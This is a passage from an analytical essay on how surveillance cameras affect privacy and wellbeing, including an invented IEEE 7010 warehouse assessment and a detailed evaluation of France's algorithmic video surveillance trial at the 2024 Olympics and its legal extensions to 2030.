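Whether the hidden camera violates the guest's rights is a separate question from whether it affects her wellbeing. If the hotel owner secretly arranged for her to win £500, so that on every account of wellbeing her life went better than if she had stayed elsewhere, he would still have wronged her. People who think that only wellbeing matters can reply that a rule against hidden cameras makes life better for everyone, since without it nobody could relax in a hotel. That is a good reason for the rule, but it explains why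 this guest was wronged by appealing to other people's peace of mind, which doesn't seem to be what she is complaining about.

Calo (2011), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, sorts most privacy harms into two kinds: the unwanted perception of being observed, and the unexpected or forced use of information about a person against that person. The first can occur without any recording, for example when people see an empty camera housing on a pole. An undiscovered camera in a hotel room ceiling causes neither kind of harm as long as nobody uses the pictures against the guest. A survey of guests would therefore give the hotel the same score with or without the camera, so the ban on hidden cameras has to be a separate requirement that doesn't depend on what guests report.

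### Assessing a warehouse camera

When people know about a camera, an assessor can at least try to measure what it does to them. IEEE 7010-2020 is a procedure for doing so, from the same series as IEEE 7000. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, who belonged to the group that wrote it, explain that it is a "recommended practice", weaker than a full standard but stronger than a guide. It has five activities:

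1. The organisation analyses the system and asks users and other affected people what good or harm they experience or expect.
2. It chooses indicators, preferably from well-tested surveys, and records the source of each and the reason for choosing it. The indicators come from twelve domains: affect (people's feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work.
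3. It takes a baseline measurement of the people affected and of a statistically similar population, and keeps measuring after the system is in use.
4. It analyses the results and improves the system.
5. It repeats the process, and corrects the indicators as it learns more.

Schiff and colleagues could not point to any examples of its use in 2020, so here is an invented one. The firm owns two similar warehouses with 200 workers each. It installs the cameras in one and makes the other wait a year. The users are the forklift drivers and the safety manager, and the other people affected include pickers, cleaners, agency staff and visiting lorry drivers. In the interviews the picker mentions his friend, so the firm adds an indicator for community. A year later it has these results:

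| Domain | Indicator | With cameras: before, after | Without: before, after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Injuries in a year, from the accident book | 12, 8 | 13, 11 | −2 |
| Affect | Anxiety yesterday, 0 to 10 (Office for National Statistics) | 3.1, 3.9 | 3.0, 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Satisfaction with life | Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 (same source) | 7.2, 7.1 | 7.3, 7.2 | 0 |
| Work | Freedom in how to do the job, 1 to 5 (Work Design Questionnaire) | 3.6, 3.1 | 3.5, 3.5 | −0.5 |
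| Community | Workers with a colleague they can confide in | 81%, 74% | 80%, 79% | −6 points |

Injuries fell by four in the first warehouse, which had the cameras. They also fell by two in the second, perhaps because both warehouses had repainted their floors. The net change is the first warehouse's change minus the second's, a drop of two injuries. Without the comparison, the firm would have credited the cameras with preventing four. Even the drop of two is weak evidence that the cameras helped, since a yearly count of 12 easily varies by three or four through chance.

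Near misses happen more often than injuries, so counting them would give a clearer result. The cameras could do this, but they would first have to run in both warehouses with the alarms off. The firm would have to either film workers covertly or tell them, which might change how they behave during this baseline period. Human observers visiting each warehouse two days a month would provide a cruder measure, but they would affect both buildings in the same way.

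The table gives the firm reasons both to keep the system and to revise it. If the firm finds through further interviews that the loss of freedom comes from a weekly list ranking workers by how many alarms they set off, it could abolish the list, shrink the alarm zone so that people can talk at the end of an aisle, and measure again after six months. It should also contact people who have resigned, because the second questionnaire will miss workers who left because of the cameras.

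### A window, a screen and a wall

In *A plasma display window?*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008) report one of the few controlled experiments on how a camera's pictures affect the people who watch them. The experiment took place in the University of Washington office above the fountain, with 90 people in three groups of 30. One group had a glass window with a view of the plaza, one had a live high-definition picture of nearly the same view, and one had a blank wall.

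The participants were students aged 18 to 34. They sat for five minutes, did four tasks that included proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, and then sat for another five minutes. Hearing the instructions for each activity raised their heart rates slightly, and the team measured how quickly they recovered. Their heart rates came down faster with the window than with the wall, but the screen did no better than the wall. People who spent longer looking out of the window tended to recover faster, but this was not true of the screen.

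The Center for Health Design (2015) points out some weaknesses in the experiment. Because the screen was laborious to move, the team ran all the screen sessions in the first five weeks and all the window sessions in the next five, and so could not assign people to the three groups at random. Only the window let in daylight, although the amount of light made no significant difference to recovery. The screen may also have had a benefit too small to detect with 30 people in each group.

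The screen also had technical limits, such as a view that did not shift when people moved their heads. But Young reports that the researchers thought the result was more likely due to participants knowing the view was not real. If so, the result is relevant to the philosopher Robert Nozick's best-known objection to hedonism, although heart rates can't establish which theory of wellbeing is right. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them.

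A later field study, *Office Window of the Future?*, had more encouraging results for the screen. Researchers put large displays in seven inside offices for 16 weeks and collected 652 pages of interviews, journal entries and emails. The staff reported better psychological wellbeing, clearer thinking and a closer connection to nature and to the people around them, but they worried about the privacy of the people on camera. The study had no comparison group, and the staff may have spoken favorably of the screens because they had just received something large and expensive.

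The passers-by gained nothing from the picture, and some respondents to the plaza survey thought it violated their privacy. This is hard to weigh against the benefit to viewers because the team measured the viewers' heart rates but the passers-by's opinions. Those opinions may not show how much the display affected someone, since a passer-by who calls it a violation may soon forget it and one who says nothing may avoid the fountain for a year. A fair comparison would use at least one measure for both groups, such as how relaxed they felt that day. Based on the experiment alone, however, the university would have had little reason to film anyone, because the viewers did no better than people facing a wall.

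### Monitored workers

Most recent research concerns digital monitoring in general, not just cameras. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) analysed telephone interviews conducted in spring 2022 with 27,242 workers in 29 European countries. About 28% said their organisation used digital devices to monitor their work and behaviour.

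Monitored workers were more likely to report each of the five health problems in the survey, after adjustment for age, education, type of job and ordinary sources of stress. The odds ratios ranged from 1.09 for headaches and for muscle and joint problems to 1.14 for accidents. The ratio of 1.12 for fatigue would raise a rate of 38% to about 41%. By comparison, each additional ordinary stressor, such as time pressure or bullying, multiplied the odds of stress, depression or anxiety by 1.85.

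The link is small, and it may not be causal. The survey asked everyone only once, so exhausted workers may be more likely to notice or resent monitoring, and employers may monitor jobs that were already unhealthy. The adjustments could also hide part of a real effect. If monitoring harms people by taking away their autonomy, holding autonomy constant removes some of that harm from the estimate.

Several studies suggest that the details of a system matter more than whether it monitors workers at all. Zhang, Ling and Yang (2026), in *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being*, surveyed 435 delivery drivers in three rounds. Algorithmic control was associated with lower wellbeing where it brought time pressure and overwork, and with higher wellbeing where it brought useful feedback and a clearer idea of what the job required. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis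 of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found better attitudes among workers whose employers monitored more openly and less invasively. Monitoring without a stated purpose was not associated with better performance.

*The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026) draws on 41 sources to make a similar distinction between monitoring that helps people improve and monitoring that punishes them. Lu presents this as a proposition to test, since much of the evidence comes from platform workers and warehouses and may not apply elsewhere. A worker might welcome the warehouse's alarm but dread its weekly list, even though both use the same pictures.

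GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025), which drew on 122 studies and on interviews, found that monitoring can detect heart problems and make workers feel safer, but can also cause anxiety, or injuries when people hurry to meet a target. Some systems judge people against benchmarks that leave out part of their work. For example, a camera that counts parcels would give a low score to a picker who stops to help a new colleague.

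### Carers, residents and drivers

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports interviews with domestic workers in Britain about smart cameras in their employers' homes. Participants felt constantly judged and feared that employers would mistake a break, or a step out of the frame, for laziness. One described losing her autonomy early in her caregiving career, when she had a heavy workload and motion-detecting cameras watched her. These interviews can't establish how common such experiences are, but they give care homes a good reason to include staff whenever they assess a camera meant for residents.

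The evidence about residents is better on falls than on dignity. In 2013 Stephen Robinovitch and colleagues published an analysis of 227 falls by 130 people, filmed in the common areas of two Canadian care homes. Incorrect weight shifting accounted for 41% of the falls, and trips or stumbles for 21%. A home could use these findings to choose exercises and furniture that prevent falls, whereas a detector would only report them. But footage of common areas is little help in understanding how residents experience a camera above the bed. There seems to be much less research on that, so a home that installs bedroom cameras will probably have to collect much of the evidence itself.

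Studies of driver monitoring also tend to measure safety. In 2017, Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported on a camera system that monitored truck drivers for signs of fatigue. An alarm in the cab reduced fatigue events by 66%, and an alarm combined with a report to the employer reduced them by 95%. The larger reduction is a strong argument for reporting to the employer, since a truck driver who falls asleep can kill people. But the figures don't show whether drivers became more afraid of losing their jobs, or whether the employer used the reports to shorten shifts or to dismiss drivers.

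Being watched can also change behaviour in less obvious ways, though the findings are mixed. In a British experiment from 2006, people put nearly three times as much money in an honesty box for drinks when a picture of eyes hung above it. But two meta-analyses that Stephanie Northover and colleagues published in 2017 found that such pictures did not make people more generous overall. Real cameras may have different effects. In a 2024 experiment with 54 people, Kiley Seymour and colleagues found that participants who knew cameras were watching them became aware of hidden images of faces almost a second sooner than the others, although they reported little concern about the cameras. It is unclear whether this effect matters in daily life, but it suggests that cameras can affect people who are not worried about them.

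### Four difficulties

A firm can rarely be sure that its cameras caused a change in wellbeing. If a warehouse got a bad-tempered new manager around the same time as the cameras, the manager might be the cause of a rise in anxiety, and a comparison with one other warehouse would not reveal this. Schiff and colleagues accept that the problem is hard but argue that this is a reason to improve assessments, not to abandon them. A firm with ten warehouses could choose five at random to get the cameras first, which would make it unlikely that bad managers explained the whole difference between the two groups. It could also vary one design feature at a time. According to *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), research on AI at work rarely takes such design choices into account when it measures wellbeing. A small firm can't do any of this and should say only that the cameras may have contributed.

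People also get used to being watched. Sen observed that people in harsh circumstances may stop wanting what they never expect to get. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of very sick people who sincerely declare that their health is fine. If the picker's anxiety falls back to its old level after two years, he may really have stopped minding the alarm, or he may have stopped expecting to talk to his friend. The firm can't tell which from his answers, but it might be able to from his behaviour. It could switch the cameras off for a fortnight, with extra marshals for safety, and see whether people start meeting at the ends of the aisles again. It could also ask new recruits, who have had no time to adapt.

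An average gain in wellbeing can hide losses to some people. Suppose life satisfaction rises by 0.3 points for 180 pickers and falls by two points for 20 night cleaners, whom the cameras follow through an otherwise empty building. The average rises by 0.07 points. Reporting each group separately would reveal the cleaners' loss, but it would not settle whether the pickers' safety justifies it. Here the loss is easy to avoid, because the cameras can be switched off when the forklifts stop for the night. Where a loss is unavoidable, the people who gain could compensate the people who lose, although there may be no common scale for safety and privacy that would allow the right amount to be calculated.

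The most serious worry is that a firm will use a good wellbeing score to excuse a breach of rights. It might put cameras in the changing room, reduce theft, and produce a survey in which most workers say they feel better. IEEE 7010 does include human rights, as indicators within the domain of government, and Schiff and colleagues describe it as embracing a human rights perspective. But a manager can still decide that gains on other indicators outweigh a loss on these. The best response is to check rights before measuring anything, as Europol's method checks whether an option is right before comparing consequences. Cameras in the changing room would fail that check, whatever the survey found. Wellbeing scores would then help the firm choose between the remaining designs, such as an alarm with or without the weekly list.

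The same check should cover the assessment itself. Schiff and colleagues mention physiological data and facial expressions among the possible sources of wellbeing data, and warn that such data can be highly sensitive. The firm might be tempted to use the warehouse's existing cameras to infer from workers' faces whether being filmed makes them unhappy. In the EU, this would conflict with the ban on inferring emotions at work. An optional paper questionnaire would give the firm less frequent data, but workers could decide whether to disclose how they feel.

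## Checking a system in use: the French video surveillance trial

The warehouse could measure the effect of its cameras because it left a second building without them for a year. Governments rarely evaluate cameras in public places this carefully, but France at least required an evaluation by law when it allowed video analytics for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Anyone can therefore trace the whole translation from a law through a specification to a count of false alerts.

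The fullest account of the trial is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee had a group of independent members, including four members of parliament and two experts chosen by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. A second group represented the organisations that used the software or had a stake in it. The police and the transport companies therefore helped to judge a system they wanted to keep, and they supplied most of the figures.

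### From the Olympic law to the software

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse live video until 31 March 2025. The only permitted purpose was to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree of 28 August 2023 listed the eight things that the software could look for:

- an abandoned object
- a weapon
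- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

The value behind all eight is physical safety. The government based the list on a risk analysis for the Games, which ranked lone gunmen, suspicious bags, intrusions and dangerous crowding among the worst threats. Most of the other provisions limit how the authorities may pursue safety. A values hierarchy for them might look like this:

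| Value | Duty in the law or decree | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | No face recognition or other biometric data | Whether the software computes anything that could identify a person |
| Privacy | No links to other files of personal data | The server's network traffic |
| Freedom of movement | A prefect (the government's local representative) authorises each use, for at most a month | The log's dates and places against the authorisation |
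| Equal treatment | Relevant, adequate and representative training data | Error rates for different groups and places |
| Human judgement | The software only draws attention to an event, and nobody may base a decision about a person on an alert alone | Whether someone checked each alert before anyone acted |
| Accountability | An automatic record of alerts, a register of what staff did about them, and an independent evaluation | Staged events against the record |
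| Transparency | Notices to the public, unless circumstances rule them out | Whether passers-by noticed them |

The privacy duties are the most specific. The duty on training data does not define "representative", and the law's list of technical requirements includes no error rate.

The interior ministry narrowed the trial further when it bought the software. It gave up the option of using drones and excluded software that keeps learning from the footage. The software had to detect intrusions, crowd movements and crowding, while detecting bags, weapons, falls and fires was optional. Wintics won the contracts for the Paris region and for public transport, and Videtics won the contract for the south-east. Cannes, in the south-east, was the only town to take part, so nearly all the results concern Wintics.

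The list of events led the national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transport company, RATP, to cancel tests for a European project before the Games began. The project's software traced the owner of an abandoned bag by features such as the colour of their clothes. The French law allowed software to look for the bag but not for its owner.

### What the cameras found

Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and Cannes used the software at about 30 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. It cost roughly €0.9 million. The counts below come from the operators, and SNCF's cover 56 days of use.

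| Event | Operator and period | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 | 21% |
| Forbidden zone | SNCF, all events | 660 | 233 | 26% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, all events | 206 | 423 | 67% |
| Too many people | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 12% |
| Too many people | Paris police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 | 10% |
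| Wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Start of a fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% |

SNCF also reported that over 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, which is hard to reconcile with the table. For that to be true, about 684 intrusion alerts would have to have been correct during the Olympics alone, but SNCF counted only 660 correct intrusion alerts in all.

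Correct alerts were rarely useful. During the Olympics, RATP's staff passed only 14 of their 1,569 correct alerts to the security control room, or about one in 150 of all alerts, including false ones. Some of the other correct alerts showed the company's own workers on the tracks. SNCF had 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics. Of these, 168 were false, usually because the software mistook station furniture, a puddle or a reflection for an abandoned object. Another 81 were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 (8%) worth checking.

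The software also sometimes classed people who were sitting still, homeless people in particular, as abandoned objects. The Comité d'évaluation found no sign that anyone had used the system to target them. Even so, a person classed as luggage has some reason to feel insulted, and the statistics don't distinguish this error from a false alert caused by a puddle.

The software was poor at detecting falls and fires. In Cannes it once identified the pavement as a person lying down, and car lights and sunsets reflected in fountains set off fire alerts. Only Cannes tried to detect weapons. At first, people stretching out an arm or scratching their nose triggered alerts, while some police officers' guns did not. Later, the software detected soldiers' rifles and toy pistols.

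Alerts led to one intervention by the Paris police, seven by SNCF and a few by RATP. In Cannes, officers checked on one weapon, a blunt katana that someone had won at a funfair.

These numbers alone are not a fair reason to dismiss the software, because the Games had so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers that someone was usually already present in the area a camera covered. Football matches with ordinary staffing would have been a better test. The committee did see a benefit at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software monitored a large uninhabited area with no permanent patrols. RATP halved its response time once an alert came in, and five of SNCF's six video operators wanted to continue.

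### The events that nobody counted

None of these figures includes missed events. To count them, someone has to watch the same video as the software and note what it fails to detect, and the operators rarely had staff to spare. SNCF did compare its incident reports with the alerts and found no missed event. It also looked into overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and concluded that none of the cameras set up to detect crowding could have seen it. The overcrowding therefore went undetected, although the software had not technically missed it.

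The Paris police made no such checks on their own initiative. When members of the committee visited Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols in the forbidden zone. The members asked whether any other patrols had entered it, but nobody had checked. The police later confirmed that there had been only two.

The committee wanted staff to stage incidents, for example by leaving a bag or walking into a forbidden zone. Such tests are cheap and quite informative. If staff left 60 bags around a station and the software found them all, it would probably miss fewer than one in 20 under similar conditions. A system that missed 5% would find all 60 only about 5% of the time. But RATP declined even to test crowd movements with its own staff in a closed station, because the law permitted the software only for protecting real events and RATP was unsure whether it allowed such a test.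 A rule meant to protect the public from the system therefore made it harder to learn whether the system worked. A better law would expressly allow tests with staff who have agreed to take part.

### How the settings changed the results

Before each event, staff drew detection zones on each camera's picture and set thresholds, a process called calibration. The software did not learn during use, so the committee attributed the improvement over the year mainly to better settings and more experienced staff.

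Drawing a zone is hard because the picture is flat. The head and chest of someone standing on a platform can overlap the track behind, and the software then wrongly reports a person on the rails. Shrinking the zone prevents that, but may also exclude someone sitting on the platform's edge with their legs over the track. Operators also had to switch some cameras off when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics, because they had calibrated the system in sunshine.

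The settings were especially poor at the Cannes film festival, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days. The single officer on each shift faced about two alerts a minute, day and night. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and look. For later events, the town chose cameras mounted lower and raised the thresholds. Both officers and managers described the resulting drop in false alerts as decisive.

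Raising thresholds can also hide a problem. RATP set the speed that counted as a crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Operators often defined crowding as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, and the Cannes festival produced no crowding alerts. If a client limits false alerts without also requiring a minimum detection rate, the supplier has an incentive to raise thresholds too.

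### Three verdicts

The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the system, as it stood, did not infringe civil liberties in its design or use. It found no use outside the permitted events, places and purposes. It did find one procedural failure, the late publication of the order for the start of the Olympics. The Paris police prefect signed the order on 25 July 2024, but the police published it five days later, when the cameras were already running and it was too late to ask a court to stop them.

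Some of the evidence behind this verdict is weak. The committee could not show that the cameras had deterred anyone from going anywhere, but people were unlikely to avoid cameras they hadn't heard of. The notices were so small that even people who knew about the trial often overlooked them, and only 32 people opened SNCF's web page about it during the Olympics. In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% favoured AI cameras that detect risky situations without recognising anyone, and 76% favoured cameras that do recognise people, but only one in five claimed to know precisely what the trial involved.

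The committee also thought the software was probably not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, because it merely improves the result of work that a person has already done. This is doubtful because SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, so no person has done any work yet on most of the footage.

In their *Rapport d'information* for the Senate, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or dropping it, and recommended a longer trial. That is a reasonable reading of the numbers, but it exposes a flaw in the trial's design. The law seems to have set no result that would count as failure, so good results would have supported keeping the cameras and unclear ones led to a call for more testing.

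La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had opposed the project from the start. In a dossier for members of parliament, it argued that nobody could show that the system was necessary or proportionate, and that legalising the technology one use at a time was a dead end (La Quadrature du Net, 2023). Its representatives later told the committee that the Olympics were a pretext, that the outline of a body might count as biometric data, and that more intrusive systems would follow.

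The committee rejected the point about outlines because the law defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification, and this software identified nobody. That seems right about the software, but an operator who received an alert could still follow the person by eye from one camera to the next, as with any camera network.

### From 2025 to 2030

Later events have supported La Quadrature's prediction that the trial would not stay temporary. Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no link, even indirect, to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The objection was procedural and did not concern the cameras.

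The law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games then renewed the trial until 31 December 2027, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. According to the Assemblée's record of the debate, a member of the committee that examined the bill had warned that time had run short before the 2024 Games, particularly for the video trial. Pena, Thiébault-Martinez and colleagues, from the Socialist group, proposed allowing only the detection of abandoned bags and fires, and only during the Games. This would have kept two of the functions that had worked least well and removed intrusion detection, which had worked best. The proposal makes sense only if the aim was to keep the functions that intrude least on people, and even then keeping bag detection was questionable, because it had mistaken homeless people for luggage.

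A broader security law known as RIPOST followed in the summer of 2026. The Constitutional Council upheld almost all of it in decision 2026-915 DC. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), Article 50 does three things:

- It extends the trial to 2030.
- It allows the software around buildings and public places that face a serious risk permanently or in exceptional circumstances. A ministerial order will list them, and in September the list was still unknown.
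- It allows authorisations of up to three months, renewable for as long as the threat lasts.

The government asked deputies to restore this part of the bill, stressing that the purposes would stay the same. Its explanation, published by the Assemblée nationale, also mentioned political events, such as an international summit. Another amendment in the Assemblée's records states that the Olympic trial had demonstrated the tools' operational relevance, although the evaluation committee had written that the trial could not support any general conclusion about their relevance. Laurent Nuñez, the minister behind the law, was the Paris police prefect during the Games and told deputies in September 2024 that he strongly favoured continuing.

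The longer authorisations also weaken an older safeguard without repealing it. When the Constitutional Council approved the 2023 law, it required prefects to end an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it are no longer met. This works well for a concert, which ends within hours, but if the condition is that a railway station is permanently exposed to terrorism, the requirement may never take effect.

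### Functions that spread and values that change

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to purposes other than the one for which people accepted it. There was very little of it during the trial itself. When a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables on three nights during the Olympics, the Paris police did not yet know the cause and considered using the software to find it, but decided against it because the law might not allow it. Officers identified the animal by watching the video themselves.

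Transport operators and their staff have pressed for more uses. RATP wanted to detect fights and follow individuals without biometrics, and one of its agents wanted to find unlicensed street sellers. SNCF's operators suggested automatic searches for people. The Olympic law has also become a template for other legislation. An amendment to a bill on shops, published by the Assemblée nationale, copied the law's safeguards and applied them to software that watches customers. Supporters also tried to add shops to the RIPOST law, but a joint committee of both houses removed shops from the text.

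A parliament voting for a new use of a camera is importantly different from an operator quietly finding one, because the vote gives affected people a debate to follow and a law to challenge. La Quadrature objects to a "strategy of small steps" in which no single vote puts the whole system to the public. That is a good reason to assess all the extensions together, though it doesn't show that any one of them was wrong.

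The French system can be put to some new uses without a vote or new software if someone redraws a zone, whereas Amsterdam's counting sensors would need an update before they could send pictures. The permitted list includes "a person in a forbidden or sensitive zone", and the software works the same way whether the zone is a railway tunnel or the bench where a homeless man sleeps. The Defender of Rights, the public body that handles complaints about discrimination, warned the committee that someone could use such tools to find groups standing around in poor neighbourhoods. SNCF guarded against this by letting only administrators change the settings.

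Values can also change after a system is designed. For a 2019 article, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek read online comments about Google Glass and found that people were working out what privacy meant to them as they imagined living with the device. A survey before the launch could not have collected these views because people had not yet formed them.

Van de Poel suggests preparing for such changes by making products adaptable. This advice is hard to apply to cameras, because a system that is easy to adapt is also easy to misuse. One solution is to make functions easy to remove and hard to add. In the French trial, adding and removing functions were both hard. SNCF's operators could not switch off a camera that was giving them too many false alerts unless someone from the interior ministry was present.

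### Searching video in plain words

The list of eight events was fairly easy to enforce because a supplier would have had to collect a very large number of example videos and retrain the software to detect a ninth. In a footnote, the Comité d'évaluation observed that suppliers seemed to be moving to models that combine language and vision, and predicted that these would perform very well and be complicated to regulate.

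Such a model learns from pictures paired with descriptions, so it can compare any scene with any sentence. An operator can type "a bag with nobody near it" and get the clips that fit best, and can just as easily type "a man selling sunglasses" or "people holding placards". The list of permitted events then restricts what people may type, but no longer limits what the model can do.

The ban on face recognition also protects people less than it did, because a search by description can single out one person without using biometric data in the legal sense. For example, "a woman in a yellow coat with a walking stick" may describe only one person in a station. The committee left open whether a future law should allow searches by clothing to connect a bag with its owner.

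A model that can interpret whole scenes would probably not mistake a puddle for a suitcase or a sleeping man for luggage. Buying one could therefore help a city treat homeless people with more respect, but it would also give the city a system that can find every homeless person in the centre on request.

Blocking forbidden searches won't work, because anyone who cannot type "homeless person" can type "person lying on cardboard". It is safer to permit a few fixed sentences and reject everything else. These requirements would work for old and new models alike:

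- The server accepts only sentences on an approved list, and operators have no box to type in.
- Any operator can switch a function off. Adding a sentence, or enlarging a zone, needs the agreement of an outside body such as the CNIL.
- The software sends out the type of event, the camera and the time, and immediately erases everything else it has computed.
- An automatic log records each alert and each change of settings, and the outside body keeps a copy.
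- After every update, staff stage each permitted event and publish how many the software missed.

The rule about erasing is easy to overlook. These systems usually store a numerical description of each scene to make searching faster, and whoever holds those descriptions can later search them for something nobody had in mind during filming. SNCF's system already met a similar requirement by deleting the analysed video at once and keeping only the alert. The ordinary recordings are a separate risk because SNCF keeps them for 14 days, and anyone with access could run a new model on them.

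Each approved sentence needs its own test. "A person on the railway track" is clear enough to stage in a test, but "suspicious behaviour" should not be on the list because it would leave the meaning of "suspicious" up to the model.

None of this can stop a minister from lengthening the list, and in a democracy it probably shouldn't. But it can make each addition visible and give the outside body a chance to object. Parliament could also add three rules that the first trial lacked: a minimum detection rate for each event, a maximum number of false alerts for each event, and the removal of any event that fails two successive rounds of tests. Judging by the 2024 results, fall detection would probably be among the first removed.
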